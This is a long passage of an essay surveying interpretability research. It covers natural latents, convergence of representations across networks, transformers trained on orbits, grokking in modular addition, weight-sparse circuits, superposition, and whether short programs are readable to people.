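Two learners may still find different representations. If one representation suits every task, a version that mixes its variables reversibly may suit them equally well. This matters to anyone who has worked out one network and wants to apply that knowledge to another, because the two may be equally accurate without sharing the same variables.

### Summaries favoured by the world

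The natural abstractions claim is that the structure of the world makes certain summaries useful, so different learners should tend to find them. For example, a gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but two distant regions of it have little in common except temperature. Any learner that predicts one region from the other, whether a person or a neural network, can therefore use temperature to do it.

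Ruthenis makes the general claim in *Research Agenda* that the low-level parts of a system are independent of one another once we know its high-level state, which consists of the information repeated in all the parts. He points out that people understand biology through cells, tissues and organs, and an economy through its main actors and forces. Since human working memory is small, he takes the success of this method as evidence that the world really is divided this way.

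In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) turn part of the claim into a theorem. A latent is a variable that a model doesn't observe directly but uses to explain its observations. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observed parts of the world, such as two regions of gas. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions.

1. The parts are independent given the latent: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Once we know the temperature, the molecules in one region tell us nothing more about those in the other.
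2. The latent is recoverable from each part: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Either region alone is enough to work out the temperature.

Suppose two models make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that meets the first condition. By the theorem, if the first model's latent is also recoverable from each part, it is a function of the second model's latent, so it could in principle be calculated from the second. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

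This is because the second model's latent accounts for everything the two parts have in common. Either part is enough to determine the first model's latent, so that latent is something they have in common, and the second latent must contain it.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. The second model could use X₁ itself as its latent, since the two parts are independent once we know X₁, or it could use X₂. A latent that is a function of every permitted alternative must therefore be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the second condition.

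### Approximate summaries

Real systems rarely meet the conditions exactly, so the theorem has a version that allows for errors, measured in bits. The uncertainty about the first latent, given the second, is at most the error in the independence condition plus twice the error in the recoverability condition.

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin with an unknown bias, where every value is equally likely. Someone flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are independent given the bias. Their majorities nearly always match, and seeing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the majority in the first. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. The majority isn't a natural latent, because it leaves out how strongly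 the coin favours one side, which affects both batches.

Some pairs of observations have no useful natural latent. Suppose two film critics each like half of all films and agree on 90% of them. All four combinations of verdicts occur, so the only summary that can always be determined from either verdict alone is a constant, which can't explain why the critics usually agree. If we use the first critic's verdict as an approximate latent, the second critic's verdict leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it, and the theorem's general error bound is about 0.94 bits. The first verdict contains only 1 bit, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

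### What the theorem leaves open

Even an exact natural latent may not appear as a separate variable in a network. A model that records the position and speed of every molecule in one region satisfies the theorem, because the temperature can be calculated from that record. But the record may be far too large for a person to use, and the theorem doesn't limit how hard the calculation is.

A cost penalty can help with the size of the record. If Λ is an exact natural latent,

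I(X₁; X₂) = I(X₁; Λ) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = H(Λ)

where H(Λ) is the number of bits in the latent. The first step uses the fact that X₂ determines Λ. In the second, the last term is zero because the parts are independent given Λ, and the first term equals H(Λ) because X₁ also determines Λ. Any representation of X₁ that loses nothing useful for predicting X₂ must retain at least this much information, and the natural latent retains exactly this much. A small enough penalty on retained information would therefore favour the temperature over the full record. It would be equally satisfied with the temperature in a private code.

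Wentworth and Lorell make a similar point informally. They expect systems with limited bandwidth to represent natural latents because these are the smallest variables that carry the information needed. They expect systems with unreliable inputs to do so because natural latents can be inferred from any of many inputs. The feature rule gives a related reason to expect shared latents. A latent that can be inferred from every part of a system helps predict each part from any other, so its summed gain grows quickly with the number of parts predicted.

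These are reasons to expect convergence, but the theorem assumes much of what needs explaining. It starts with two models that already make the same predictions, agree on how to divide the world into parts, and have latents that account for everything the parts share. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner raised a broader version of this worry in 2023, arguing that the natural abstractions programme had too few experiments and that its theorems at the time did not establish that different learners would converge on the same abstractions. The 2025 theorem answers part of the objection about convergence, since it covers any two models that meet its conditions, but whether trained networks meet them has to be tested empirically.

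### Do trained networks converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks grow and train on more data, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. Their main test, described in *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten others that a vision network represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption using a language model, then counted how many of the ten images had captions among the ten chosen. Stronger language models had more matches with the vision network.

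The overlap was modest. In Koepke and colleagues' version, one vision network and one language model shared an average of 1.35 out of ten neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance. The average fell to 0.08 when the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million images and captions.

A larger collection makes the test more demanding. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car. Among millions, the nearest match in the vision network may be a car in the same pose, while the nearest in the language model is a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 35% to 62% in the larger collections, so the fall in overlap when a vision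 network is paired with a language model seems to reflect a real difference in how the two kinds of network arrange fine detail.

They also used 55 language models to test whether the original trend had continued. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, models stronger than those in the 2024 study aligned less closely with vision models than the old trend predicted. A straight line fitted to the older models predicted the newer ones' alignment worse than a simple average did. On two tests closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued.

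Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity scores rise with a network's size even when the representations are unrelated. Wider networks have more dimensions in which representations can resemble each other by chance, and deeper networks have more layers from which a researcher can pick the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairings between images and captions many times, recomputed the best match each time, and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones.

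They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when they measured similarity with linear CKA, which compares the overall arrangement of all the inputs. It stayed near 0.85 when they measured similarity by the overlap of nearest neighbours. They concluded that networks increasingly agree about which inputs are close together, but not about the distances between them.

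The dispute over the overall arrangement is unsettled. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that picking the best match among all layers before correcting for chance can itself remove a trend. In one family of language models, the correction changed a correlation from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction after the correction.

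Similarity can also arise without learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with untrained weights and 0.612 between trained ones. High similarity between two trained networks may therefore come partly from their shared design. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but adds that there is no consensus on what the representations converge to.

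The feature rule roughly predicts this agreement on broad categories and disagreement on detail. Knowing that something is a car helps predict both pictures and text, whereas knowing its exact pose helps much more with pictures. But these studies compared existing networks without varying the number of tasks or the penalty on cost, so they can't show that either caused the agreement.

### Planets without Newton's law

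*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a subject whose best summary is already known. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict the planets' positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses of the sun and the planet and the distance between them. His law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover.

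Vafa and colleagues simulated planets orbiting a sun in 10 million different solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict their next positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect.)

The researchers tested whether the network had learned anything like Newton's mechanics by training it further on small sets of new problems and examining how it extrapolated. If it had organised orbits by mass, relative position and relative velocity, it should have made similar predictions for orbits with similar values of these quantities. In 100 such problems, it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

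They then trained the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force, and searched for the formula that best described its answers in each of five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force depended on a mass but not on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave Newton's law every time.

Simpler subjects gave similar results. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on the moves of an object along a line of five positions. The transformer's top prediction was always a legal move, but after further training on new problems, it scored only 0.48 out of 1 for giving the same answer to sequences that ended at the same position. They also retrained networks to reconstruct the board in the game Othello. These networks often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal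 next moves.

This is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee the summary a scientist would choose, but weaker evidence against the idea that predicting many kinds of things favours shared parts. The network was trained on a huge number of solar systems but only one kind of task, for which representing the force has no obvious advantage over representing the ellipse. A network that also had to predict tides, rockets and falling apples would gain more from a feature for force. A theorem shows that agents able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of their environment, but it doesn't apply to a network that only predicts positions.

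The network's design also contributed to the failure. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues point out in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) that Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin an unrelated starting code. The network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Without an accurate map of space, it could hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

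Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves, using a simpler set of orbits. They added noise to past positions so that small errors would not build up. They then used linear probes to look for variables describing the force on the planet and the shape of its ellipse. The results depended on how many past positions the network could use.

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for shape of ellipse |
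|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network represented Newton's force almost exactly when its input was two positions. With 100 positions, it represented Kepler's ellipse instead and predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Restricting the input therefore made prediction worse but produced the representation that physicists regard as deeper.

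The ellipse is no less readable than the force, since astronomers have used it for four centuries. It also closely fits the definition of a natural latent. In noise-free data, any long enough stretch of an orbit determines the ellipse and the planet's place on it at each moment, and these determine every other stretch. The force at one moment doesn't meet the first condition, because two stretches of the orbit still share much information even when we know that force. Newton's law was the same in every simulated solar system, so a network could build the law's effects into fixed weights without having a variable for it.

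## What trained networks show when a cost is imposed

Liu and colleagues changed what a transformer represented by limiting how many past positions it could use. Other researchers have limited or penalised the size of a network's weights, the number of its connections, its width and the cost of running it. The best evidence that imposing a cost makes networks easier to interpret comes from limits on connections, while limits on width tend to make them harder to interpret.

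### Small weights and clock arithmetic

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add whole numbers modulo 113, so that 100 plus 50 makes 37. They trained it with strong weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got all the training pairs right, but it took about 10,000 passes through the training data to get nearly all the test pairs right.

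By examining the weights, Nanda and colleagues found that the network adds numbers by rotating around a circle.

1. It gives each number an angle. In the simplest version, the number a is a/113 of the way round the circle.
2. It adds the two angles using trigonometric identities. For 100 and 50, this gives one full turn plus 37/113 of another.
3. For each possible answer c, it turns back by the angle of c and takes the cosine of the angle that remains. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is 37.

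With a single circle, the answer 36 would score about 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. The network avoids such near ties by using five circles, on which the number a goes 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as far round as it would on the single circle. No wrong answer comes close to the right one on all five.

The five waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the scores with a formula fitted to these waves, the loss on new pairs fell. Removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance. Someone who knows the formula can therefore predict what the network will do, so this representation is understandable, at least to a specialist.

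The researchers also tracked the algorithm during training by measuring the loss with only the five frequencies kept, and again with only those five removed. The algorithm formed gradually while accuracy on new pairs was still low. Accuracy jumped later, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. Without regularisation, the delayed jump didn't happen.

Barez and colleagues describe an explanation in which a circuit that memorises competes with one that generalises, and the two differ in how efficiently they use weights. Suppose memorising takes one unit of weight size per training pair, while generalising with the rotation algorithm takes 1,000 units however many pairs there are. Weight decay would then favour memorising for 500 pairs and the algorithm for 3,800. This explanation predicted that a network that had already generalised would go back to memorising if its training set became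 small enough, and experiments confirmed it.

Later papers disagree about whether weight decay creates the algorithm or only cleans it up. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) reports that weight decay acts as a threshold for the wave structure to form in two-layer networks. But *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found much of the structure in networks that had not generalised. Some had trained on so many wrong labels that they got only 0.4% of answers right. Idealised networks built from the wave positions extracted from their weights got 95.8% right.

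*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a possible reason. It proves, for a simplified network, that different frequencies compete within each neuron as training reduces the loss, and that the winner depends on the neuron's random starting weights. In the paper's account of grokking, the network first memorises, then weight decay removes the remaining noise and sharpens the waves. So reducing the loss may produce most of the order, while the weight decay penalty may make that order clean enough for people to read and for the network to work on new pairs.

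Other results make it hard to generalise from this example. Zhang and colleagues' network learned modular division without weight decay, and in the study of description length as a regulariser, an L2 penalty moved networks away from perfect solutions. Weight decay is also standard in training large language models, which are still hard to interpret.

### Small weights and short formulas

*Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) studies a restricted network in which weight size and formula length are the same quantity. The network's inputs are 0 or 1, and its first-layer weights are −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit checks one condition. A weight of 1 requires an input to be 1, a weight of −1 requires it to be 0, and a weight of 0 means it doesn't matter. In the basic version, the network outputs 1 if any condition holds.

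For example, "exactly one of the two inputs is 1" becomes

(x₁ and not x₂) or (not x₁ and x₂)

The first hidden unit has weights 1 and −1, and the second has −1 and 1. Variables appear four times in the formula, and the first layer has four nonzero weights, whose squares also sum to four. In general, the smallest sum of squares that a first layer can have while computing a function equals the length of the function's shortest formula of this kind.

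Mingard tested whether a penalty on weight size would make a network learn the shortest formula for a task. One task was to say whether the number of 1s among the first four of seven inputs is odd. The shortest formula for this has eight conditions, in which variables appear 32 times in total. In one example, the network reached 89% accuracy on new inputs without the penalty and 100% with it. The penalised network's weights matched the shortest formula exactly, so the rule could be read from them.

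When the function depended on five or more inputs, the penalty no longer helped the network learn it. The shortest formula was so long, and so few settings of the weights computed the function, that training didn't find any of them. With all seven inputs, variables appear 448 times in the formula, although a person can describe the same function as "the number of 1s is odd". The penalty favours what is short in the network's representation, where this function is much longer than in English.

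Mingard trained these networks by a random search over weight settings instead of gradient descent. The link between weight size and formula length also depends on restricting the weights to −1, 0 and 1. In an ordinary network, we can replace a ReLU unit that has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, with 100 copies whose weights are all 0.1. Each copy contributes a hundredth of the original output, so the total is unchanged. The sum of squared weights is 2 in both versions, so an L2 penalty is the same for both. A penalty on the number of connections is much larger for the second version, which has 200 connections instead of 2.

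### Fewer connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code at OpenAI. They limited the number of connections by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They fixed the number of nonzero weights in advance, so this is a budget rather than a penalty.

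To measure readability, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. One task was to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do it while every other part was held at its average activity. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which is roughly a probability of 86% on the right answer. Circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

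The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) later in the network uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. That value determines the closing mark.

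The researchers tested their understanding of a circuit for nested lists. The model detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over the text so far, and closes two brackets instead of one if the average is high enough. The researchers predicted that a long list would lower the average and make the model close too few brackets. It did, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence of an understandable representation than a small circuit alone, because they used their explanation to predict a mistake that nobody had been looking for.

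But Gao and colleagues explained only three circuits in this way, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. In more complicated circuits, a concept was often still spread over several units that also served other functions. The researchers also limited activity in the models, allowing only about one in four internal values to be nonzero at the places where they applied the limit. They found that some limit on activity helped in addition to the limit on weights, so the gain in readability doesn't come only from having fewer connections.

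With the total number of parameters fixed, allowing fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller and predictions better. The wider model has a slightly longer description, even though it has the same number of connections. The weights' values take the same number of bits, but each doubling of the total number of parameters adds about one bit per nonzero weight to record its position. The wider model is still easier to interpret, perhaps because each unit has fewer connections.

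Limiting a model's connections also conflicts with limiting the computing it needs. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, partly because current processors are built to multiply full blocks of numbers and gain little when zeros are scattered among them. A developer who pays for computing would therefore choose the dense model. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and they had trouble keeping sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

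Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with simple maps translating between their internal variables. In one test, they changed the sparse model's variable for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. If this works more widely, people could use readable sparse models to study the efficient dense models that developers deploy.

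### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A small circuit is only useful as an explanation if the full model works the same way. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main comparison on three language tasks. Sparse models had clearly smaller circuits on two tasks, but on the third the advantage was smaller and appeared in only some of the models.

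Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 units that did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible task of choosing between "he" and "she" took about 10 units. Training would not have rewarded the nonsense rule, so the search must have assembled the circuit from parts that normally do something else.

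In another test, the model had to choose a pronoun for the first of two people in a sentence. The search for circuits used only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Many of the resulting circuits failed completely when both people had the same gender. The full model got 81% of these cases right, so it can't have been relying on the opposite of the second person's gender.

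Drori blames the search method and doesn't conclude that sparse training has failed. The results also come from a harsher version of the search, which set the removed units to zero instead of their average. This gave smaller circuits, but Drori suspects it made them less faithful. With averages, the circuit for the ordinary pronoun task needed around 100 units. Gao and colleagues had checked that removing a circuit badly damages the model's performance on its task, but that test doesn't rule out a wrong account of how the circuit's parts work together.

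Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid the problem by examining one weight at a time. They set the weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change. A language model then writes a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "near verbs of speaking". To test the rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies. The rule passes only if this undoes at least 75% of the effect of zeroing the weight, restoring it everywhere else undoes no more than 25%, and the rule applies to no more than half of the text.

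The comparison covers four models. Two have the same architecture and were trained on the same collection of simple stories, but only one is sparse. The percentages below are for nonzero weights.

| Model | Rule works on new text | Rule works reliably across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
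| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models. Under the stricter test, the sparse one has about six times the share of readable weights. This supports the claim that limiting connections helps, and the evidence doesn't depend on finding circuits. But about 85% to 90% of the sparse models' nonzero weights failed the stricter test, so the networks as a whole are still far from readable. Knowing a rule for when a weight matters also doesn't explain what the weight contributes.

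### Too few dimensions

Limiting a network's width has the opposite effect. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress artificial features into a layer with fewer units than features, then reconstruct them. The networks kept only the most important features when features were often active at the same time, but when features were rarely active, they stored more features than the layer had units, a strategy called superposition.

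For example, two units can represent five features, A to E. Each pair of unit values is a point on a plane, and the features are assigned directions spaced 72 degrees apart. To read a feature, the network measures how far the point lies in that feature's direction. If only A is active, A reads 1, its neighbours B and E read 0.31, and C and D read −0.81. A ReLU unit can subtract a threshold of 0.31 and rescale the result, which gives 1 for A and 0 for the other four.

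The method fails when certain features are active together. If A and C are both active, their directions add up to a vector in B's direction. The readout is then 0.62 for B but only 0.19 each for A and C. After the threshold, the network outputs B, which is absent, and misses A and C.

Whether this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each of five features is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active in only about 2% of the cases in which any are. Storing all five is then worth the occasional mistake. If each is active half the time, two or more are active in 81% of all cases, and the network does better to store only two features cleanly.

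Superposition makes individual units hard for a person to interpret. When two units represent five features, the first unit takes the value 1 for A, 0.31 for B or E, and −0.81 for C or D, so a reading of 0.31 could indicate either of two unrelated features. Activating A also raises the raw reading for B, which can make them look connected even if they are unrelated. Superposition also makes features harder for tools to recover. A linear probe, which computes weighted sums of the units, can undo a simple rotation but can't recover five independent features exactly from two units.

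A penalty on width can therefore make a representation smaller but harder to read, which fits Olah's view that networks with too little capacity have confused concepts. It also helps explain why Gao and colleagues got better results from wider models. Their limit on connections discouraged the network from spreading a concept over many units, and the extra width gave concepts room for their own units. Interpretability calls for fewer connections but more width, so an objective that penalises size in general could cancel the benefit of sparse connections by making the network narrower.

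### Cheaper attention

Developers already restrict some parts of language models so that they need less memory or computation to run. In standard attention, each head has its own keys, which determine which parts of the text it attends to, and its own values, which determine what information it copies. Grouped-query attention saves memory by having several heads share one set of keys and values.

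*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The models had to identify the right person in a sentence with two names, continue a repeated sequence and recall a fact. Venkatesh removed attention heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until performance fell by 80%. The table shows how many removals this took.

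| Model | Names | Repeated sequences | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | couldn't do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(For facts in the smallest Qwen model, Venkatesh's text gives eight removals instead of one.)

The numbers of removals are not directly comparable, because removing a shared set of keys and values disables all the heads that use it, which is six or seven heads in the Qwen models. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model has 56 such sets, while the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model has 384 separate heads. If each removal disables a different set, six removals take out about 11% of the Qwen model's attention, compared with about 6% for Pythia's 22 removals on the same task. By this measure, the Qwen model is more concentrated only for facts,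 where the removals take out 2% of its attention and 13% of Pythia's.

The location of the critical heads raises another doubt. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both names and facts is in the first layer, on which every later layer depends. Removing it may damage the model's processing of text in general, which wouldn't explain how the model handles names or facts. Venkatesh's control for the names task, removing a random head from a middle layer, doesn't rule this out.

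Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, training method and how they split text into tokens. With only three models of each kind, the comparison can't separate the effect of sharing keys and values in attention from the effects of these other differences. A proper test would train matched models with and without shared keys and values. Even a positive result would show only that a few components are critical, which could help a monitoring tool but wouldn't mean that a person could understand them.

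### Scale without an added cost

The hopeful claim also implies that networks should become more readable as they predict better. Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel tested a version of this in 2023 with nine vision models and more than 130,000 human responses. Participants saw images that strongly or weakly activated a unit, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made units easier to understand. None of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet from 2014, the InceptionV1 network that Olah found more interpretable than AlexNet.

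This is evidence against steady improvement with scale, but only for individual units. If larger models store clear features in superposition, their units could remain confusing even as their features improve.

Language models don't show a simple trend either. In Venkatesh's Pythia models, the number of removals needed for facts fell from 135 to 50, then rose to 93 as the models grew. Gao and colleagues found that training their sparse models on more text improved predictions but generally made circuits larger. Urdshals and colleagues found that language models became harder to compress as they learned.

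*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite trend for models trained to be readable. The researchers' company, Guide Labs, labelled over a trillion tokens of text using a library of more than 33,000 concepts. Its models have an extra component that must identify these concepts, and each prediction is the sum of contributions from known concepts, unlabelled concepts and a remainder. Users can see how much each concept contributed and strengthen or suppress it.

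Madsen and colleagues trained models of this kind, and ordinary ones for comparison, with amounts of computing that varied a thousandfold. The concept component made prediction slightly worse, but the effect did not grow with scale. Larger models identified the concepts more accurately and used them for more of their predictions. The largest, Steerling-8B, scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing in training.

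These are a company's claims about its own models, and they don't show that scale alone makes networks readable. Identifying a labelled concept is a prediction task, so a stronger model should do better at it for the same reason that it predicts text better. The training objective also rewards readability directly instead of penalising cost. If the results hold up, they suggest that developers can make models readable by training for readability, with a modest loss of accuracy, rather than relying on simplicity to produce it.

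### Order without a penalty

Kumar and colleagues' skull networks had orderly internals when they were bred and disorderly ones when they were trained by gradient descent. This difference did not come from a cost in the objective. The way a network reaches a solution can therefore affect how readable it is, even when the final output is the same.

The comparison doesn't show whether a penalty would have tidied the disorderly network, but the type of penalty would probably matter. Merging that network's duplicated units would lower a penalty on the number of connections, but it might not lower an L2 penalty, which can be the same for one ReLU unit as for 100 weaker copies. Neither penalty depends on whether a unit represents an eye or a mouth, so even a network without duplicates might divide the picture in a way that no person would choose.

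## Whether a short representation is one people can understand

A penalty on length doesn't reward a network for having a unit that represents an eye or a mouth. It could still lead to parts that people recognise if the shortest description divides up the world the way people already do. Ruthenis argues for this in *Research Agenda*. He plans to compress a large and varied collection of data into a separate, symbolic model of the world, rather than train an ordinary neural network. But if his reasoning is right, it also supports the last step of the hopeful claim, from a simple representation to one that people can read.

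### From compression to familiar parts

The argument has five steps.

1. The world divides into parts that people can understand in steps, each simple given the earlier ones.
2. The shortest description that loses no information takes advantage of this division. It states whatever several parts have in common once, at a higher level, and doesn't repeat it for each part.
3. A powerful enough compression method would therefore find the same levels that people use.
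4. Length depends on the language. If the trainer counts it in a language that people can read, such as Python, the result is a Python program and not a list of network weights.
5. Python may be a clumsy language for describing the world, so the shortest program may define a better one and use that for the rest. But the definitions also count towards the length, so they should be short and build on one another in simple steps.

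Suppose a compressed model of hospital records uses the term q47, which it defines as "q12 and q30". In turn, q12 means a temperature above 38 degrees, and q30 means a high white blood cell count. A doctor who traced q47 back to these measurements would see that it roughly means "infection". Ruthenis expects people to read the whole model this way, tracing unfamiliar terms back to plain Python and then working forwards again. He compares the effort to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

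The first step generalises from cells and economies, which people understand through their parts, but these examples are evidence only about things people have managed to understand. Biologists looked for decades for simple rules that predict a protein's shape, and the program that now predicts it well, AlphaFold, is a large neural network.

The second step relies on the idea behind natural latents. A model can store natural latents in a private code, so the argument depends heavily on the choice of language in the last two steps.

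### A model that defines its own language

Any general-purpose programming language can imitate any other by means of an interpreter, a program that runs code from the other language. This is why changing the reference language changes complexity by at most a constant:

K_Python(x) ≤ K_other(x) + c

Here K_Python(x) and K_other(x) are the lengths of the shortest programs for x in the two languages, and c is the length of an interpreter for the other language, written in Python. The constant c is the same for every x, so it matters less as models get larger.

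Suppose a model takes a million bits in Python, a private language would make it 1% shorter, and an interpreter for that language takes 5,000 bits. With the interpreter included, the private version takes 995,000 bits, which is 5,000 fewer than the Python version. For a model of a billion bits, the same interpreter is worth including if the private language saves more than 0.0005%. Measuring length in Python therefore does little to stop a large model from using a private language.

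The trainer could penalise definitions ten times as heavily. The interpreter would then add 50,000 bits to the penalty, so a saving of 1% would justify it only for models above 5 million bits. Models larger than that would still have the problem, and a program doesn't label which lines define a language and which lines use it.

Ruthenis accepts that the model may define its own language, but replies that people can read the definition. It is in Python, and it is short because every bit of it counts towards the length penalty. He thinks this penalty rules out opaque languages such as neural networks, because the program would have to specify each of the network's parameters separately.

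But a short program can also generate parameters by training. In Yang and colleagues' method for measuring description length, Bob ends up with a trained network even though Alice never sends him any weights. A Python program could decompress data in the same way, by training a network on the data it has unpacked so far and using the network's predictions to unpack the next block. People could read every line of the training code, but the network would be as opaque as any other, and its weights would add nothing to the program's length.

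A program that encoded the world's structure directly might be shorter still, as Ruthenis expects. But there is no general method for finding the shortest program, and a search that stops early could easily return a program that trains a network.

A short representation can be hard to understand even when the parts of its language have fixed meanings. Hobbyists have built computers out of gliders in the Game of Life. If a model had to be written as a starting pattern for the game, the shortest accurate pattern might be a computer running some unrelated program. A person could name every glider in it without learning what the program was doing.

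Ruthenis also argues that translation into a readable language should add only a fixed amount of computation. But the inequality above guarantees a fixed addition only to length. An interpreter typically takes several steps for each step of the program it runs, so the extra time grows with the program's running time. The inequality also doesn't limit the work needed to find a readable version.

### Short code that is hard to follow

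People may struggle to understand a definition even when it is short and written in Python. The expression "n & (n − 1)" equals zero exactly when a positive whole number n is a power of two. It works because subtracting 1 changes the last 1 in the binary form of n to 0 and any zeros after it to 1, while "&" keeps only the 1s that both numbers have in the same place. For 8, the two numbers are 1000 and 0111, which have no 1s in the same place. A longer program that halves n until it is odd and then checks whether the result is 1 is much easier to follow.

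Code golf is the sport of writing the shortest possible code. Ruthenis expects some of it in his compressed model and thinks practical adjustments could reduce it. But if an obscure version is shorter than a clear one and predicts equally well, a length penalty with any positive λ favours the obscure version, so the adjustment would have to come from a different penalty.

A definition can also be perfectly clear without letting people predict what follows from it, as with the rules of the Game of Life.

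Python is probably more readable than a table of weights, though some short Python programs are probably still obscure. Ruthenis can accept this as long as this particular world can be described without obscure programs. Nobody has tested that assumption at scale.

### What people know but cannot say

Ruthenis's main evidence for the assumption is the human mind. People have a detailed model of the world, and they can pick out its concepts, explain them and reason with them. He takes this as proof that a powerful model can be readable, at least to the mind that contains it.

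Much expert knowledge doesn't fit this description. Native English speakers say "a big red bus" and not "a red big bus", but few can state the rule. A chess master may feel that a position is bad before finding a reason, and the reason may have little to do with the feeling. Even if the reason is wrong, the master may still be right about the position.

In a footnote, Ruthenis grants that people may reach parts of their own knowledge only through intuition. He says a model that people understand as well as they understand their own knowledge would be "symbolic enough", though he expects to do better. This standard may be too low for someone inspecting an AI system. A chess master can use an intuition without being able to read it, but an outsider sees only the judgements it produces. If the system's most valuable knowledge is intuitive, the inspector will be able to read only the less valuable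 part.

Science is a better example for Ruthenis, because researchers have accumulated an enormous amount of knowledge in a form that others can follow. But they make it readable because they need to communicate it. Science therefore shows that a large readable model can exist, but not that compression would produce one.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

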